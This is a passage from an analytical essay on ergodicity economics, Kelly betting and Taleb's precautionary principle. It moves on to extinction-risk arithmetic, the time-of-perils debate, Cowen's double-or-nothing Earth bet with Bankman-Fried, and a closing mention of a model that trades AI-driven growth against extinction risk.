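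But this defence is milder than the original charge. Peters and Adamou now describe growth maximisation as an alternative to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility theory. They also prove that for any sufficiently smooth and invertible utility function, there is some wealth process under which maximising the function's expected value maximises growth. An economist who can explain almost any choice by picking a utility function could therefore explain it as easily by picking the wealth process the person believes he faces. Growth maximisation makes firm predictions only when researchers know the process independently, as they do in a laboratory.

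Peters and Adamou argue that growth maximisers will end up with more resources than everyone else, so evolution might also favour them. *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems* (2024) models agents who maximise expected value using subjective probabilities, which mutate at random. Selection favours agents who predict gambles successfully, and the population comes to look risk averse. Such a process could explain why people behave as if they had roughly logarithmic utility, but that would give expected utility theory a foundation rather than refute it.

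### The LessWrong debate about Kelly betting

Users of LessWrong, a forum about rationality, debated a similar question in 2021. In *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM claimed that the Kelly criterion is really about repeated bets and how they compound, and that no other strategy beats Kelly more than half the time, whatever the bettor's utility function.

Abram Demski, in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021), replied that repetition makes no difference to someone who maximises expected money. When returns are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values, so he should stake everything every time. In the comments, Demski used a double-or-nothing bet with an 80% chance of winning, for which the Kelly stake is 60%. If the player starts with $100, the results after ten rounds are:

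| | Stake everything | Stake 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $10,995 | $2,165 |
| Median | $0 | $687 |
| Result if he wins all ten (11% chance) | $102,400 | $10,995 |

The mean of $10,995 already accounts for the 89% chance of losing everything. Someone who prefers the Kelly results must therefore care about something other than expected money, and Demski thinks the best explanation is that people value money roughly logarithmically. SimonM agreed that Kelly betting maximises logarithmic utility, but thought repeated bets were a more useful way to explain it to people who don't know their own utility function. By the end, they disagreed mainly about emphasis.

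Demski's more original suggestion was that Peters is developing a frequentist decision theory. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, so they can average over the possible results of a single event. Frequentists define a probability as a frequency in a long series of trials, and Peters similarly evaluates a decision by placing it in an endless series. He therefore faces the old frequentist problem that one event can belong to many different series.

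Demski also complained that Peters chooses what to average arbitrarily, since measuring growth by ratios amounts to taking a logarithm. Peters and Adamou's formula partly addresses this objection because, for the continuous processes they study, the dynamics determine the utility function up to its scale and starting point. But the formula doesn't determine which dynamics to assume for a decision someone will make only once.

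Participants also considered maximising the median result, which gives approximately the Kelly rule over many multiplicative bets. Demski rejected this as a general principle because it ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. In the casino example, with a 1% daily chance of ruin, the median gambler is solvent after 68 days and ruined after 69, so someone looking only at the median would see no danger in a 68-day plan. Using a lower cut-off, such as the worst 2% of outcomes, doesn't fix the problem, because if every option carries an unavoidable 10% chance of the worst result, they all look equally bad.

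In a later discussion under *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* (2023), the writer Gwern argued that expected value works if people apply it to the whole game. Gwern had solved a 300-round version of Haghani and Dewey's coin game by working backwards from the last round to find the best stake at every point. The game capped winnings, so even a player who cared only about expected money shouldn't always stake everything. The best stakes were often close to the Kelly stakes but sometimes very different. A strict Kelly bettor did substantially worse than one who used the best stakes, because 300 rounds weren't enough for the long-run argument to hold.

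### What Taleb's argument needs from Peters

Taleb's contrast between one day and a hundred days at the casino doesn't depend on Peters's argument. It needs only the formula for repeated hazards, which anyone calculating the expected utility of a whole plan will use. The advice to keep stakes small compared with one's wealth doesn't depend on his argument either, since it follows from logarithmic utility as well as from the growth rule.

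The accusation against economists depends on Peters's work. It fails against expected utility theory, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who plans for decades using a one-year expected return. The idea that caution comes more from circumstances than from personality also depends on his work, and it has some experimental support, but only for gambles without ruin.

Peters's method lends little support to Taleb's rule that survival comes before costs and benefits, since it can't rank two unavoidable risks of ruin. The rule conflicts with expected utility theory because it violates the continuity axiom, not because of ergodicity. Continuity requires that some gamble between ruin and a great benefit be exactly as good as keeping what one has. No such gamble exists if no benefit can justify even the smallest chance of ruin.

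In practice Taleb makes exceptions for very small risks, such as a pedestrian's risk of death, which he dismisses as close to zero. Someone who accepts a tiny risk of death for an ordinary benefit is treating death as a very large but finite loss, which expected utility theory can handle. Rao says that economists who model long-run choices often have to assign a value to death or bankruptcy, and doesn't know how Peters's approach would supply one.

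## From one gambler's ruin to human extinction

Taleb tolerates a pedestrian's small risk of death, but he wouldn't let humanity run a similar risk. He ranks risks by how much life expectancy they threaten. One person's death is a smaller loss than the deaths of all that person's family and friends. Human extinction is far worse, and the death of the entire ecosystem is the worst case.

The ranking follows from his habit of imagining that exposure to a risk repeats. A pedestrian's yearly risk of 1 in 47,000 stays small over one lifetime, but a species with the same yearly risk of extinction would have one chance in 1.7 billion of lasting a million years. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds that people who care about their descendants can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but this hedge doesn't work against extinction.

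Individual deaths also tend not to spread. A pedestrian killed by stepping into traffic doesn't cause others to do the same, and the death may even make them more careful. Taleb therefore welcomes risk-taking by individuals and small firms, as long as the failure of one doesn't cause the rest to fail.

### The precautionary principle of 2014

Taleb turned this ranking into a policy rule in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, which he wrote with Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam. Under this rule, if people suspect that an action could severely harm the public, nobody should take it until scientists are nearly certain it is safe. The 1992 Rio Declaration has a milder version, under which a lack of full certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection. Taleb and his co-authors drop the cost condition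 and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action.

They apply the rule only to harm that is both systemic and irreversible. To qualify, a harm must be able to spread beyond where it starts, and its size must have fat tails. Wealth has fat tails because one person can own more than billions of others, whereas human weight has thin tails because no single person weighs enough to change the total much. For a local disaster, even a terrible one, they recommend ordinary risk management.

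The next step in the argument is that small risks accumulate, because anyone who accepts one risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next. If regulators approved 7,000 technologies, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity, the combined chance of extinction would be about 50%.

They then argue that ruin is infinitely harmful. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the time it lasts, and extinction lasts forever. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can make up for it.

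The burden of proof falls on those who favor a risky action, because proof that it causes extinction would arrive too late to be useful. A run of harmless trials proves little, just as surviving one pull of the trigger doesn't show that a revolver is empty. Uncertainty also counts against the action, because a wider range of possible outcomes makes ruin more likely. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that people who distrust climate models should want more caution about the climate.

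Taleb and his co-authors apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops. Modified plants can cross with wild ones and spread too far to be recalled, and farmers grow the same few varieties over huge areas. In 2014, almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified. Traditional breeders changed crops slowly and locally, so a bad variety usually died out before it spread far. Nuclear accidents can do great harm, but scientists have studied them extensively and the damage falls far short of global. Taleb and his co-authors therefore accept cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power but would invoke the principle for large amounts. Taleb disclosed that an American nuclear industry association had paid him to lecture on risk in 2011.

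Taleb and his co-authors explain how a genetically modified plant could spread everywhere but not how it could end humanity, and plenty of things spread worldwide without ruining anyone. They would answer that the developers must prove safety, because nobody can foresee every effect in a complex system. But that reasoning would also count against many other widely adopted inventions. They compare the argument that the crops prevent famine to urging poor people to play Russian roulette, but everybody knows that the gun in Russian roulette is loaded, whereas it isn't known whether the crops could end humanity.

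### Whether extinction has infinite cost

Doing nothing also carries some chance of extinction, since an asteroid could hit the Earth while we wait. If extinction is an infinite loss, every option has an infinite expected loss, and a one in a billion risk is as bad as a one in two risk. The growth rule fails in the same way when it requires the logarithm of zero. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that strong precautionary principles are paralysing because both regulation and inaction carry risks. Taleb and his co-authors reply that he ignores the difference between local harm and global ruin. That is a fair answer for everyday risks, but not for asteroids, because inaction could also lead to global ruin.

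"The Precautionary Principle" avoids paralysis mainly by treating some risks as "practically of probability zero". Life has survived trillions of small natural variations a day for three billion years, so nobody needs to worry that scratching their nose will end the world. This is sensible, but any probability above zero, however small, gives an infinite result when multiplied by infinite harm. The paper itself says that a probability we expect to be zero produces infinities if we are uncertain about it.

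They could instead treat every risk below some threshold as zero, but this would conflict with their argument that small risks accumulate. With a threshold of one in a million, policymakers could ignore 700,000 separate risks just below it, which together would carry about a 50% chance of extinction. The survival record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only the inhabitants of a planet where life survived can examine such a record.

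A better repair is to compare the probabilities of extinction first and consider other costs and benefits only when those probabilities are equal. We could then rank all the options, but even the smallest reduction in extinction risk would outweigh everything else. Ford, Kay's co-author on the critique of Peters, makes a similar objection on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who look for the most cost-effective ways of doing good. He argues that if ruin is a totally special case, we must either drop everything to prevent asteroid strikes or admit that we can't make decisions in a world where one might happen.

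The infinite-cost argument also assumes that benefits are finite. A technology that might cause extinction might also prevent it, in which case the potential harm and the potential benefit are both infinite. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, describes a more general version of the problem, in which any act might have infinitely many good and bad effects, so its finite effects make no difference to its expected value. Taleb and his co-authors avoid some of these cases by preferring to remove the source of a threat, since new interventions can create new systemic risks, but this approach doesn't work for threats such as asteroids, whose source nobody can remove.

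The alternative is to treat extinction as a very large but finite loss. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) takes this approach to experiments at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. It considers limiting the risk of catastrophe to well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, but accepts that a cost-benefit analysis might show this to be too strict. Scientific progress might save many future lives, and that benefit has to be weighed against a small chance of disaster.

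How strictly we should limit extinction risk depends on how many lives extinction would take or prevent. A 10⁻¹⁵ risk of killing today's eight billion people is an expected loss of 0.000008 lives. If extinction would also prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss is about ten lives. Nobody knows the right number, but with any finite number, a risk twice as large is twice as bad, so we can compare options.

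### Constant and falling extinction risks

The claim that ruin is certain makes it harder to argue that its cost is infinite. If humanity is bound to die out before long anyway, an extinction today destroys only a limited future. The philosopher David Thorstad works this out in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose every century of human existence has value v and carries a risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

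v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six and compares it to Russian roulette. His figure includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, but if the risk of extinction alone were one in six in every century, the expected value of the future would equal that of five centuries. For that value to be infinite, the risk would have to fall towards zero, or the value of each century would have to keep growing exponentially.

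With a constant risk of one in six, humanity has the same 16% chance of surviving ten centuries as a player has of surviving ten rounds of Russian roulette. The long-run chance depends on whether the risk falls, and how fast:

| Risk per century | Survives 10 centuries | Survives a million years | Survives indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in 6 | 16% | practically 0% | 0% |
| Starts at 1 in 6, falls by a tenth each century | 31% | 17% | 17% |
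| Starts at 1 in 6, halves each century | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 in 6 for two centuries, then 0.01% | 69% | 26% | 0% |

The chance of long-term survival also depends on the initial estimate of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put the risk of extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and subject experts at about 6%. If those were constant risks per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 90% using the superforecasters' estimate and 54% using the experts'.

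The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a technological civilisation passes through a "time of perils" and becomes much safer if it survives. Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient, prudent and united. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thinks Aschenbrenner's result depends mainly on the assumption that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast.

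Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far enough. The technologies that created today's dangers will keep improving, which suggests that risk could rise. He also finds Ord's hopes too vague. For instance, a united world would have 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, so unity alone would make safety at most about 20 times more important to a government. The scenarios that make the future enormously valuable require risk to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more and stay low for perhaps a million years.

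In his model, reducing this century's extinction risk is worth much more if humanity soon reaches safety. If the risk is a constant one in six per century, removing all of this century's risk raises the value of the future from five centuries to six, and cutting it by a tenth adds only a tenth of a century. But if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards, the same cut of a tenth adds 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut adds only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

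Richard Yetter-Chappell, another philosopher, replies that the time of perils doesn't have to be likely, because even a 1% chance of a future worth a million centuries is worth 10,000 centuries. Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that 1% is far too high without strong evidence. We can invent any number of extreme futures, such as one where everybody must listen to Christmas carols forever, and most of them deserve minuscule probabilities. Yetter-Chappell says in the comments that he was explaining how expected value works, and that the time of perils is much more credible than the carols. His arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish whether the probability is 1% or a billion times smaller.

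### Cowen's bet with Bankman-Fried

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist. In the transcript, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Bankman-Fried said he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means maximising its expected value. Cowen then proposed a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing.

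Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths couldn't interact, since humanity might otherwise have colonised the second one anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know the odds, but accepted the hypothetical. He never explicitly said he would play, but Cowen took that as his position and suggested that repeated play would lead to "nonexistence", as in the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a game with an infinite expected payoff. Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

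FTX collapsed that November. The judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud called him "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". Cowen (2024) then reposted his exchange with Bankman-Fried in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*.

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. If anything is left, there are 1,024 Earths. After 100 rounds the expected number is 7.2 and the chance of survival is about 6 in 10³⁰.

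This is a harder case for expected-value reasoning than Taleb's version of Russian roulette. There the prize was $1 million a round, so the expected gain from the whole plan peaked at five or six rounds and then fell. Here the prize grows with everything already at stake. Each additional round raises the expected value, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, even though he is certain to destroy everything if he plays forever.

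### The EA Forum debate about ergodicity

A contributor to the EA Forum has proposed ergodicity economics as a solution. He recommends using expected value for single or additive gambles and Peters's approach for repeated, multiplicative ones. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, could then refuse to keep playing Cowen's game without claiming that extra lives matter less when there are already many. He simulated 500 worlds in a version of the game where each round has a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending it. The last surviving world ended after 59 rounds.

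He also gives the example of laboratories that look for dangerous viruses in order to prepare vaccines. A charity might keep funding them because each grant has a high expected value. A leak could cause the pandemic that the work is meant to prevent, and repeated grants would increase that risk. This is a good reason to assess the whole funding programme, but an ordinary expected-value calculation can do that if it includes the chance of a leak from every laboratory.

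The proposal also depends on how we describe a gamble. Ford points out that any finite series of bets is equivalent to one larger bet. Two rounds of Cowen's game amount to a single bet with a 26% chance of four Earths and a 74% chance of none. A rule that rejects the series but accepts the single bet is inconsistent. The contributor concedes that a single play remains a problem for utilitarians.

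One commenter objected that the post only gives a reason not to be risk-neutral, and that a risk-averse utility function leads to the same advice. With square-root utility, one Earth has a utility of 1, while Cowen's bet has an expected utility of 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, so the player refuses even the first round.

The commenter is right about Cowen's original odds, but some risk-averse players would accept the 90% version. A player with square-root utility accepts the first round because its expected utility is 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27, compared with 1 for declining. He accepts every later round too, because the comparison is the same however many Earths he has. His chance of surviving 200 rounds is about one in 1.4 billion.

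A utility function with an upper limit avoids this. Suppose the utility of c Earths is 1 − e^(−c), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The player refuses the 51% bet. He accepts the 90% bet twice, which gives him an 81% chance of having four Earths. He then stops, because four Earths have a utility of 0.98 and another round would give him only a 90% chance of a utility just under 1.

Many utilitarians dislike this solution because it values each additional life less than the last. The commenter accepts that drawback but argues that any rule that depends on how much we already have will share it, including one based on ergodicity.

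*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It models a social planner who weighs faster economic growth from advanced AI against the chance that it causes extinction. If the planner is more risk-averse than someone with logarithmic utility, extra consumption can add only limited utility, and the planner tolerates very little extinction risk however fast the economy grows. A less risk-averse planner tolerates much more, especially when growth is faster. The more risk-averse planner is almost as strict as Taleb, but can still choose the smaller of two extinction risks when neither is zero.
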